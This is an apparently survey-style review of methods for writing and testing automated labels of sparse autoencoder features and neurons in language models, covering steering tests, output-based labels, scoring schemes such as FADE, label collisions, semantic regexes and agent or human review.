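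In the experiments, each group of comparable prompts had at most 11 members, so the activations within it varied in at most ten directions. Typically, more than 99.9% of the length of a steering push lay outside those directions. More prompts would cover more directions, and if ordinary text varied the activations in every direction, this proof would no longer apply. A linear fit could still be misleading because the model's response is curved or because features vary together.

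Such fits were misleading in practice. In the ablation experiments, a linear probe predicted the direction of an effect much less reliably than the gradient did, though partly because the probe read only the last token. A second comparison avoided that problem by steering at the last token. For the features with the largest probe coefficients, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the real effect of a small push, and it had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of these features, depending on the model.

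Guo and colleagues tested several candidate features in each of 28 combinations of model and task, steering each feature at its maximum activation. The score used to discover the features ranked the one with the largest response first in 3 of the 28, about as often as chance would. The gradient ranked it first in 16. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found, across several steering methods and tasks, that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour were not the best for controlling it.

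The proof also applies to labels, because prediction scores use only activations on observed text. Even a perfect detection score doesn't show whether the feature helps the model, hinders it or does nothing. The percentages don't apply to labels, because a person may guess a feature's effect from its label better than a linear probe would, since words on one subject tend to follow one another. The gradient can't replace a label either, because it gives the effect on one chosen output and doesn't describe what the feature does elsewhere.

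### Labels written from outputs

A feature might need two labels, one for its encoder weights, which determine when it fires, and one for its decoder direction, which determines what it adds. The two don't have to correspond to the same words. Liu and Deng (2026) examine them separately in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* In Llama 3.1 8B, many features in early layers align with particular tokens the model reads, and many features in late layers align with particular tokens it is about to write.

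*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to label a unit by its effect on the model's output. VocabProj multiplies the unit's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores, then lists the tokens with the highest and lowest results. TokenChange runs the model on 32 short random texts, with and without the unit amplified, and lists the tokens whose scores change most. In both cases, GPT-4o mini turns the list into a label.

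They compared these labels with ordinary ones, written from activating text, for about 12,000 SAE features and neurons in four models. Each label took two tests:

- In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. The label passes if the first five activate the unit more strongly on average.
- In the output test, the model writes text with the unit amplified, and again with each of two random units amplified. GPT-4o mini has to pick the set of texts that fits the label, and guessing would succeed a third of the time.

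Labels written from inputs generally scored higher than labels written from outputs on the input test and lower on the output test, often by large margins of up to 15 to 30 points. Labels that combined both sources usually did best on both tests. The exception was on the input test, where a set of neuron labels that their creators had already selected for high simulation scores did slightly better.

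A label that combines what activates a feature with what the feature does can be more informative than either alone. For example, one feature fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, and amplifying it promotes the concept of war. The label "business competition" would omit this effect, while "war" would mislead anyone looking for text about battles. Together, the inputs and the effect suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

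To see how often the two sides differ, the researchers compared both kinds of label by hand for 100 features of Gemma 2 2B:

| Relation between the two labels | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| The output label is a more general version of the input label | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

All of these labels had passed both tests, so the sample leaves out features for which one of the labels failed. The two sides probably differ more often among features in general.

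Both tests are lenient. If a feature fires on one in ten uses of "stop", and each of the five sentences written for the label "the word stop" contains one ordinary use, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them activates the feature. The label then passes if the other sentences don't activate the feature at all. In the output test, a label only has to fit text from its own feature better than text from two random units, so a vague label can do well. The results are good evidence that the two sources contain different information, but a label that passes both tests could still be far from accurate.

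Output labels can also help with features that never fired on the text researchers searched, since an ordinary explainer has no examples to work from. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the tokens and labels from their two methods to write prompts for 1,850 such features. The prompts activated 62% of the features trained on the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, but only 9% of those trained on MLP outputs. Most of the successful prompts were just a start-of-text marker and a single token. These prompts are so unlike ordinary text that they may reveal little about a feature's usual role.

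### Four scores for each label

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, give every label three scores for prediction and one for intervention:

- **Clarity:** a language model writes new text to match the label, and the score is high if this text activates the unit more strongly than random text does.
- **Responsiveness:** a language model judges which existing passages express the concept, and the score is high if those passages activate the unit more strongly than the rest.
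- **Purity:** this uses the same passages but asks whether the strongest activations belong only to the concept. The score is the average precision, which falls when unrelated passages also activate the unit strongly.
- **Faithfulness:** the researchers change the unit's activation by a range of factors while the model continues random texts, and a language model judges how many continuations express the concept.

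This use of "faithfulness" is narrower than the usual one, since it covers only the unit's effects. If *R*<sub>0</sub> is the share of continuations that express the concept when the unit is set to zero, and *R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest share at any factor, the score is

$$\frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\, 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

For example, if the share rises from 5% to 24%, the score is 0.2. The table gives averages for 1,000 neurons and 1,000 SAE features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B.

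| Units | Source of the labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Activating text | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE features | Activating text | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| SAE features | Tokens the feature promotes | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

For SAE features, labels based on promoted tokens have the best faithfulness and the worst clarity, which fits the results of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. The faithfulness gain of 0.08 is modest. The same labels from activating text averaged 0.17 in another comparison, so a difference of 0.04 may be noise, but the gain is twice that.

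When Puri and colleagues added 20 worked examples to the explainer's prompt, the labels described features' inputs better but not their effects. Clarity rose from 0.53 to 0.61 and purity from 0.70 to 0.73, while faithfulness went from 0.17 to 0.16. Someone who improves labels using prediction scores alone could easily miss that the new labels are no better for guiding steering.

The score of 0.01 for neurons doesn't show that nearly all their labels are wrong about the neurons' effects. If changing a single neuron can't make the model write about anything in particular, no label for it could score well. The interventions also differed, since the researchers multiplied a neuron's current activation but set SAE features to multiples of their maximum. Multiplying hardly changes a neuron whose activation is close to zero on a random text. The score also misses units that suppress a concept, because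 a concept that seldom appears can't become much rarer.

### Choosing features to steer with

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, also scored the same features for inputs and outputs, but without written labels. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction most promotes, using the same projection as VocabProj. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on the list. For the output score, they amplify the feature strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that ranks highest as the next word. If that token has rank *r* and probability *p* in a vocabulary of |*V*| tokens, the score is approximately

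$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

They sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in early layers tended to have high input scores, and features in late layers tended to have high output scores. Features in the middle layers had low scores on both. Few features scored high on both.

A feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Amplifying it moderately produced an ordinary sentence about a teacher, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

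The first feature does have an effect. "School" often follows "primary", so the model seems to be continuing as if it had just read "primary". The output score misses this because "school" isn't on the list. Both scores also use the same list, so a feature can score high on both only if it promotes the same tokens it fires on. Few useful features would do that, since words seldom repeat immediately. The result shows that one list of words rarely covers both a feature's inputs and its effects, not that features with clear inputs lack clear effects.

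The output score is still useful for practical steering. Dropping the features that scored below 0.01, about 60% of the total, raised the average number of listed tokens per generated text by about 0.4, from a baseline between 0.5 and 0.6. Dropping the same number of features at random made no significant difference.

Arad and colleagues also report a two- to threefold improvement on AxBench, a steering benchmark where SAE features had done badly. That improvement is over the published scores, which their own features already beat without any filtering. Filtering then raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. The filtered averages cover only the concepts whose features passed, and those concepts may have been easier. Checking effects helps in choosing features, but steering with the chosen features still did worse than prompting the model, which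 scored about 1.07.

### Redundant features and forced effects

Intervention tests can mislead too, because removing a feature may change nothing if other features compensate for it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) therefore removed features in groups. In one task, Gemma 2 2B has to recall from the prompt which word goes with certain trigger words. Removing nine features together cut its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others that were about as active left it at 93.6% on average. Removing a group can reveal a contribution that removing features one at a time would miss. But as the researchers point out, the result doesn't show that each of the nine is necessary, so it can't confirm their individual labels.

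A feature may also have effects that the test doesn't measure. Liu and Deng identified features that influence attention in the next layer, either by changing what a token's position attends to or by making that position more likely to receive attention from later positions. Removing such a feature typically changed the relevant attention at least nine times as much as removing a comparison feature. A feature like this could be important without promoting any particular words, and both the output test and FADE's faithfulness score would probably miss its effect.

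Successful steering shows what a feature can do when forced, which may not be what it normally does. To compute the output score, Arad and colleagues add ten times the strongest feature activation on the prompt, a value few features would reach on ordinary text. Some features, like the one in Bal's artificial model, can steer a concept that they never fire on. Hoang and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders with random, untrained parts edited a model about as well as fully trained ones, so a successful edit is weak evidence that training found a feature the model uses.

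Removing a feature where it naturally fires is a better test of its normal role, but the result can depend on the prompt. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts and compared the changes in the model's token scores. Of 10,632 features selected for their role in recalling which country a city is in, only 25 met the criterion for a consistent direction of change. The criterion is strict, and more than half of the features fit none of the study's categories. A feature reasonably labelled "France" could also count as inconsistent if removing it favoured "Japan" in one sentence and "Spanish" in another.

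The problem is worse for features that help the model perform an operation. A feature that helps copy a word from earlier in the prompt may promote "apple" in one context and "car" in another. An explainer given the feature's effects only on prompts about fruit could produce the label "promotes names of fruit", which would be as misleading as a label based on too narrow a set of activating examples.

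## Vague labels and labels shared by many features

Anyone testing a label, by prediction or by intervention, must first decide what it means, and the wording often doesn't make that clear. Even a label with a clear meaning may fit dozens of features or describe only one of the things a unit responds to.

### Labels with more than one reading

GPT-4 labeled one GPT-2 XL neuron "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". Huang and colleagues point out that this leaves unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. The phrase "related to", which appears in more than 30% of GPT-4's neuron labels, is just as vague. For example, "Mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both.

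Suppose a tester checks the punctuation label on ten full stops and ten question marks. The result depends on how the tester reads the label:

| The neuron fires on | Label read as "full stops only" | Label read as "all sentence-ending punctuation" |
|---|---|---|
| Full stops only | Precision 1.00, recall 1.00 | Precision 0.50, recall 1.00 |
| Full stops and question marks | Precision 1.00, recall 0.50 | Precision 1.00, recall 1.00 |

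The two neurons behave differently, but the label fits either one perfectly if the tester chooses the reading that suits it. This makes the label hard to refute and also helps it seem plausible, because someone looking at activating examples will tend to settle on the reading that fits those examples. Huang and colleagues removed debatable matches from their test, so their average precision of 0.64 includes no penalty for vagueness.

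*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes a feature of Llama 3.1 8B labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". The feature fires on "cup of coffee" and "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone. A preceding phrase such as "cup of" or "drank" seems to matter most, and the label doesn't mention it. The label could still be defended as correct, because poison in a cup is arguably a drink.

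Other loose labels fail more clearly. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a feature that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions. Texts written to match that label didn't activate the feature at all, but texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly.

An explainer may still produce vague labels when told to avoid vague phrases. The prompt in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* forbids phrases like "Concepts related to", but one of the resulting labels is "Events, particularly those related to conflict, competition, or problematic situations".

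### One label for many features

When many features share a label, the label doesn't identify any of them. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) calls this descriptive collision. It is the reverse of polysemanticity, where one unit has many meanings.

McCann analysed labels that experts had written for 722 SAE features of two models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. The experts used 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features.

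To measure how well labels identify features, McCann uses bits of information, where each bit halves the number of candidates. If there are *N* features and *n<sub>a</sub>* of them have label *a*, the labels supply on average

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

Identifying one of eight equally likely features takes three bits. If four of the eight share a label and the others each have their own, knowing the label leaves an average of (4/8) × log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 1 bit still needed, so the labels provide two of the three bits.

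Identifying one of the 722 features takes 9.50 bits of information, and the experts' labels provide 6.65. The 2.85-bit shortfall leaves someone who knows a feature's label with, in effect, about seven features to choose from. The label "plural nouns" applies to 101 features.

### When a shared label misleads

These figures depend on which features the experts labelled. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for the features that a model relies on for particular tasks, such as choosing between "has" and "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". Such a search will turn up many features for plurals, and 13 of the 15 most common labels concern singular or plural forms. A random sample of the same size would probably have fewer collisions, but a full dictionary with labels as short as these experts' (about three words per feature) would probably have many more.

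A label shared by several features can also be accurate for all of them. Researchers train a separate autoencoder for each layer, so if a model carries information about plurals through several layers, each layer may have its own feature for it. This can't explain every shared label, though. The 101 "plural nouns" features come from 18 combinations of layer and component, so at least one combination has six or more, and all ten features labelled "she" come from a single combination. Some of these may be duplicates, since *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that autoencoders can learn separate features with almost identical directions.

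In other cases, the shared label is too broad. According to the experts' notes, some of the "plural nouns" features fire in algebra or in scientific text, so the label has low precision for them. If two features fire on different text, no label can have perfect precision and recall for both. Much of collision may be the familiar problem of broad labels, seen across a whole dictionary instead of one feature at a time, though McCann treats it as independent of the known faults of labels.

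Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, show that the label "plural nouns" can leave out differences between features. They trained their own autoencoders on Pythia-70M and found several features for plural nouns in its token embeddings, the vectors the model starts from. The words that activate one of these features most strongly refer to people, such as "men" and "children". For another, they mostly refer to objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks", and for a third they relate to religion and the arts, such as "saints" and "poems".

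All three features affect the verb that follows. When the researchers set any one of them to its value on the singular noun, the model's verb preference moved at least halfway to its preference in the matching singular sentence. The label "plural nouns" therefore describes what these features do fairly well, but it is a poor guide to what activates them most. The researchers also found groups of features with nearly identical connections to the rest of the model, and giving one of those groups a shared label would lose little information.

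McCann expects collision to be at least as bad for machine-written labels but didn't measure it. Counting identical labels might miss most collisions, because language models rarely use exactly the same words twice. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features in Llama 3.1 8B whose labels mention coffee, but only three share the exact label "references to coffee". Those three fire on different words and steer the model differently. One of them responds to the letters "coff", and suppressing it made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin".

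Five coffee features in layer 18 all have different labels, so McCann's measure would find no collision among them. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to match each label and tested all five features on every set. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly in only two of the five sets, while guessing would get one right on average. The test is small, and short phrases put features that need more context at a disadvantage, but the result suggests that differently worded labels may not help anyone choose between features.

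### Scoring whether a label identifies its feature

A detection score can't expose collision, because it only measures whether a label predicts one feature's activations. If "plural nouns" scores 0.95 for one feature, it may score just as well for others. McCann therefore proposes a discrimination score, which tests a label against the *k* features that most often fire on the same text as the feature *f* being labelled:

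$$S(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g}\Pr\big[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big]$$

Here *g* is one of the similar features, *t*<sup>+</sup> is a text on which *f* fires and *g* doesn't, and *t*<sup>−</sup> is a text on which *g* fires and *f* doesn't. *J* is the probability that a language model, given the label, assigns to the feature firing on the text. If *f* fires on plurals in algebra and *g* on plurals in recipes, the label "plural nouns" gives the model no reason to prefer either text, so the score is about 0.5. The label "plural nouns in algebra" should score close to 1.

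EleutherAI's test with similar features, in which detection accuracy fell to about chance, worked in much the same way but could include text that activated both features. McCann's version leaves such text out, but it can't score a label against an exact duplicate of *f*, or against a feature that fires on everything *f* does and more, because no text activates *f* without also activating the other feature. McCann hasn't yet tried the score on real features.

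McCann also suggests a correction that takes less compute: dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. This seems too crude to be useful. A label that scores 0.95 but covers two features would drop to 0.475, below the 0.5 that a useless but unique label gets by chance. Adding an irrelevant word to a label would also avoid the penalty.

### Several labels for one unit

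One remedy for polysemantic units is to give each of them several labels. PRISM, the method introduced in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, writes five per unit:

1. It collects 1,000 text excerpts spread across the top 1% of the unit's average activations.
2. A second model turns each excerpt into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into five groups.
3. Gemini 1.5 Pro labels each group from its 20 most strongly activating excerpts.

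The average similarity of the five labels is a measure of polysemanticity. One GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning got labels about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

Kopf and colleagues scored these labels with the AUROC test used for GPT-4's labels, on the same 60 GPT-2 XL neurons. The table gives the averages.

| Labels | Average of the five | Best of the five |
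|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| PRISM labels taken from other neurons | 0.52 | 0.65 |

GPT-4's single labels averaged 0.64. Comparing this with PRISM's 0.85 overstates PRISM's advantage, because the 0.85 counts only the best label, chosen after scoring. Choosing the best of five raises the average from 0.52 to 0.65 even when the labels come from the wrong neurons. A typical PRISM label is therefore about as accurate as GPT-4's single label, though the best one fits much better than selection alone would explain.

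The test also doesn't show whether the five labels together cover everything a neuron responds to, even though such coverage is the main reason to use several labels. Adding a label can never lower the recall of the whole set, but the added label may be wrong. Every neuron also gets exactly five labels, so a neuron with one meaning gets five versions of it, and a neuron with eight has some of them merged. One resulting label is "Food, specific locations, and activities/routines, often involving a change in direction or state", which is so broad that few texts would contradict it.

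PRISM did much worse on SAE features. Its best labels averaged 0.57 for GPT-2 small and 0.54 for Gemma 2, and the average over all five labels was as low as 0.43 for Gemma 2. Averaging activations over long passages may partly explain this, since SAE features activate on few tokens. The published formula also gives no credit for ties, so a feature that activates on neither the matching text nor the random text would score 0 rather than 0.5.

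*SAGE* (2025) also considers several explanations for each SAE feature, but tests and revises them over several rounds instead of fixing their number in advance.

### A structured language for labels

Huang and colleagues doubt that English is the right medium for labels. Researchers could restrict explainers to a more precise form of English, but readers would then need training to interpret it. If readers need training anyway, Huang and colleagues argue, an existing formal language, such as a programming language, might be better.

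*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) proposes labelling features with a notation based on regular expressions, or regexes, which programmers use to describe patterns of characters. A semantic regex can also describe forms of a word and categories of meaning. The researchers developed the notation by looking through thousands of features on Neuronpedia and adding a new element whenever they found a recurring pattern they couldn't express.

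| Element | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | The exact string "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | Forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | Members of the category, such as "red" and "blue" |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "Green" in "Green Party" but not in "green apple" |

Elements can follow one another, be optional, or be alternatives separated by a vertical bar. The feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" would be written `([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol won't:])[:symbol stop:]`. The notation also forces the explainer to choose between `[:symbol .:]` and `[:field sentence-ending punctuation:]`, a choice it can avoid by writing "specifically periods".

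The table compares semantic regexes with the better of two free-text methods. The scores are averages over 100 features per layer, and GPT-4o mini both generated the labels and scored them. Clarity, purity and faithfulness come from *FADE*, so faithfulness here refers only to the effects of steering.

| Score | GPT-2 small, free text | GPT-2 small, regex | Gemma 2 2B, free text | Gemma 2 2B, regex |
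|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Detection | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Fuzzing | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Purity | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Faithfulness | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as free text. That is fair for clarity, the score that best exposes overly broad labels, but it overstates the regexes' accuracy on the other scores. The regexes may be too narrow and miss some activating text. They were also at a disadvantage in the comparison, because the explainer had only a short description of the notation and received 10 examples per feature instead of 20. A stronger model, GPT-4o, didn't close the gap in purity for GPT-2 small (0.74 compared with 0.86).

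Semantic regexes are more consistent than free-text labels. When the explainer labelled the same feature from different random examples, it produced identical regexes 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the two free-text methods. In Gemma, two features in different layers that fire on "Advertisement" both got the label `[:symbol Advertisement:]`, while their free-text labels differed. Boggust and colleagues count this as an advantage because it helps people find redundant features. McCann's less compute-intensive correction, however, would halve both labels' scores.

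To test whether people understand the notation, the researchers gave 24 AI experts labels for 12 GPT-2 small features. For each label, participants wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one similar phrase that shouldn't. The researchers measured how much more strongly the feature fired on the best of the three than on the fourth. Participants did at least as well with semantic regexes on 9 of the 12 features.

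Extra detail in the free-text labels sometimes misled people. One feature fires on phrases like "expected to", and its free-text label added that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction. So when a participant had to write an example that shouldn't activate the feature, they wrote a sentence that merely mentioned the phrase, but the feature fired strongly on it. The regex, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, doesn't encourage this mistake.

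Boggust and colleagues respond to Huang and colleagues' concern about training by noting that participants needed little instruction and asked more questions about the free-text labels. But all the participants worked with language models, and many had probably used regular expressions before. The researchers also chose features for which both labels were accurate, so the study shows how well people can use a good label but doesn't test whether they would notice a bad one.

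Short labels can leave out useful information. One feature fires strongly on days of the week in full sentences, but the regex `[:field days of the week:]` led many participants to write a single word, such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The free-text label mentioned specific events, and participants who saw it wrote longer phrases that activated the feature more strongly.

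Semantic regexes also don't remove vagueness, because their fields and contexts still contain ordinary English. The regex `[:field musician:]` describes a feature that fires on the names of famous musicians, but a reader could reasonably expect the feature to fire on "guitarist" too. A program needs a language model to decide what counts as a musician before it can check such a label, so the notation falls short of the formal language that Huang and colleagues had in mind.

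## Methods for writing more faithful labels

An ordinary explainer writes a label once and gets no feedback on its accuracy. Most methods for writing more faithful labels add this feedback, such as the unit's activations on new text or the scores of rival labels. Researchers report gains for nearly all of these methods, but they often measure the gain with the same score they used to revise or select the labels.

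### Revising labels against counterexamples

Bills and colleagues tried feedback in 2023. After GPT-4 labelled a neuron, they asked it for possible counterexamples, measured the neuron's activations on them, and had GPT-4 revise the label. If the label is "the word stop", for example, GPT-4 might propose "the bus stop". If the neuron doesn't activate on that phrase, the word alone isn't enough, and GPT-4 can narrow the label. But if GPT-4 proposes only phrases the neuron does activate on, such as "don't stop", it will keep the broad label.

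OpenAI reports that revision raised the labels' scores but gives no figure. Simulation is a poor measure of the benefit of revision, because the original label "the word stop" and the corrected label "stop after don't or won't" can both get a perfect score.

Ma and colleagues, who developed the near-miss test, also use a tree-based method that refines labels over several rounds. They give the labels a structured format with separate components, partly to handle features that respond to more than one thing. They report that both the refinement and the format improve the labels. A gain on near misses would be more convincing than one on random text, as long as the explainer hasn't seen the near misses used in the test.

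### Choosing the best of many labels

Instead of revising one label, a researcher can have the explainer write many and keep the best. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, used this approach to label all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B:

1. GPT-4o mini writes 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons. Each time, it sees a different selection of 10 to 20 strongly activating examples.
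2. A simulator predicts the neuron's activations from each label on 20 other strongly activating passages and five random ones.
3. The label with the highest correlation wins.
4. The researchers fine-tune GPT-4o mini on the winning labels. The new explainer then writes 25 labels for every neuron in the model, and the simulator again picks the best.

These neurons can have large positive or negative activations, so each neuron gets one label for each sign. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to act as the simulator, which keeps the cost to about $0.05 per neuron.

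Labels for the same neuron can score very differently. For one neuron, the label "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. The examples included a notice to shareholders and text in Russian and Italian, so an explainer with one attempt could easily have missed what they had in common. The original GPT-4o mini needed to sample about 150 labels per neuron to match the best of 50 from the fine-tuned explainer.

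To compare these labels with human ones, one of the researchers labelled 100 random neurons by hand, testing labels with the simulator and writing about three per neuron. On new passages, the machine's labels had an average score of 0.61 and the human's 0.55. The simulator might have scored the machine's labels too high because it was trained on similar ones. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 70B, which had no such training, and the machine's labels averaged 0.38 and the human's 0.34.

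The machine thus keeps its advantage with a different scorer, although it had 25 attempts against three, which would favour almost any explainer. But both scorers used the same kind of test set, with four strongly activating passages for every random one, so neither comparison is much of a test of precision. Choi and colleagues also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. They concluded from early use of the labels that steering needs precise descriptions and a score that measures precision.

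### Agents that test rival labels

An AI agent can write its own test prompts, run them and revise the label without human intervention. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) start with a label a language model wrote in one attempt. For each candidate label, their agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, then measures the activations. It ranks the candidates on seven measures, identifies weaknesses in the best ones, and proposes new labels. If labels with different meanings do about equally well, the agent reports all of them and flags the feature as polysemantic.

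One feature's original label described expressions of knowledge and understanding, particularly in technology and troubleshooting. Prompts that matched this label activated the feature no more than control prompts did. All four revised labels mention informal French. For the top-ranked one, the average activations on matching and control prompts were 2.5 standard deviations apart.

The same example shows how noisy such small tests are. Two of the revised labels use almost the same words to describe colloquial French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting. For one label, the matching prompts activated the feature much more than the controls did (a difference of 2.2 standard deviations), but for the other they activated it less (−0.7).

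The main result is how often a revised label came out on top:

| Explainer | Features | Original label ranked first | A revised label ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 37% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 21% | 79% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 17% | 83% |

These win rates can't establish that revision improves the labels, although Marin-Llobet and Ferrando present them as a consistent improvement. Each original label competed against four revised ones, so if all five were equally good and their scores varied independently, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time. Revised labels won about that often with Gemini and Claude, and less often with GPT-4o mini. If the revised labels tended to score alike, they would win less than 80% of the time by chance, so some of the improvement may be real. A fairer test would compare the original label with a single final one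 on new prompts.

The ranking also uses the same seven measures that guide the revisions, and one of them seems to reward vague labels. It marks one or two random tokens in activating text, prompts a language model to answer whether the label implies that those tokens caused the activation, and counts each "yes" in the label's favour, although a precise label should usually get a "no".

The whole process is fairly cheap. With GPT-4o mini, it takes 13 calls and costs $0.006 per feature, compared with $0.0002 for a label written in one attempt. But the extra work doesn't reliably raise conventional scores. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, an agent's labels scored slightly below those of EleutherAI's standard software.

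*NeuronScope* (2026) also uses agents to label polysemantic neurons, and one agent repeatedly revises the labels to maximise precision. This addresses the most common fault, which is that labels are too broad, but precision alone favours labels that are too narrow, such as "stop after don't".

### Putting a feature's direction into words

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, train a language model to label a feature without seeing any text that activates it. The model receives a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation. At one layer, the researchers add the feature's direction to the model's activations on some of the prompt's tokens:

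$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar n\,\frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

Here *h* is the activation vector at a token, *d* is the feature's decoder direction, and *n̄* is the average length of the activation vectors at those tokens. The constant *α*, usually 0.2, sets how strongly the activation is altered. Training changes only the layers after this point, which learn to turn the altered activations into a label. The training data are up to 48,000 labels from Neuronpedia, after a language model has filtered out those that fit their examples poorly. Once trained, the model can label a new dictionary for the same layer without running any text through it.

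A language model then judged whether the new labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for features outside the training data. The best version used Gemma 3 27B and features from layer 16:

| Test features | Number | Agreement before training | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the same filter as the training data | 1,000 | 1.6% | 52.3% |
| Passed a stricter filter | 1,000 | 1.2% | 56.1% |
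| Passed the stricter filter, from the start of the dictionary | 200 | 2.5% | 80.5% |

This type of autoencoder is trained to prioritise the features at the start of its dictionary. Agreement was much lower for features from layer 53, at 25% to 52%. All the test features had passed a filter for clear examples and well-supported labels, so agreement would probably be lower across a whole dictionary.

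These results show that the model can recover much of a label from the direction alone, but not that either label is faithful. Neuronpedia's labels come from strongly activating examples, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may inherit the labels' errors. When the two labels disagree, the new one can be the better one. Neuronpedia describes one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", whereas the new label is "forever", the word on which the feature's activation consistently peaks.

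Another limit of labeling a feature from its direction is that the model is not given the encoder weights, which determine when the feature fires. If two features had the same direction but fired on different text, this method would have no basis for giving them different labels.

According to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), a model fine-tuned to describe its own features does so better than other models, even more capable ones. *SAEExplainer* trains an explainer with activation scores as the reward, so the feature's behaviour influences the labels more directly than when a model learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels.

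Labels from these models can be tested in the same ways as any others. Transluce, the research lab where Choi and colleagues worked, has released a simulator for scoring such labels. Labels written from directions have an advantage in testing because none of the activating examples for a feature outside the training data has influenced its label, so all of them can serve as test cases. Testers would still need near misses, and they would need interventions to test claims about effects.

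### Human review of doubtful labels

*DECODE* brings people back into the labelling process. Three language models label each feature, and each label gets a fuzzing, a detection and an embedding score. The software shows an expert the feature's activating examples, the phrases on which the labels agree, and the scores. The expert assigns the feature to one of five categories, and a classifier extends the expert's judgements to features that nobody has inspected. To make good use of the expert's time, the software first suggests typical features, then ones the classifier is unsure about, and finally ones on which several classifiers disagree.

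In the case study, three experts each spent about two hours on a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma 2 9B. The table gives the range of their results, including the classifier's extensions.

| Category | Meaning | Share of features |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The labels capture what the examples share | 45–51% |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 43–46% |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a pattern in the form of the words | 0.4–7% |
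| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, field or tone | 1–4% |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 0.1–0.3% |

An expert sometimes has to compare features to notice that they divide words oddly. For example, one feature fires on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but another fires on "state". Each label could be roughly right for its own feature, so reading either one alone would not reveal the division.

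To check the categories, one of *DECODE*'s creators and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the 233 features that at least one expert had categorised by hand. Rules based on the scores alone reached a macro-F1 (the average F1 across the five categories) of 0.36 and put 58% of the noisy features in the "well explained" category. Single experts, with their classifiers, reached only 0.37 to 0.41, but they recognised 67% to 87% of the noisy features, compared with 10% for the rules. The three experts together reached a macro-F1 of 0.62.

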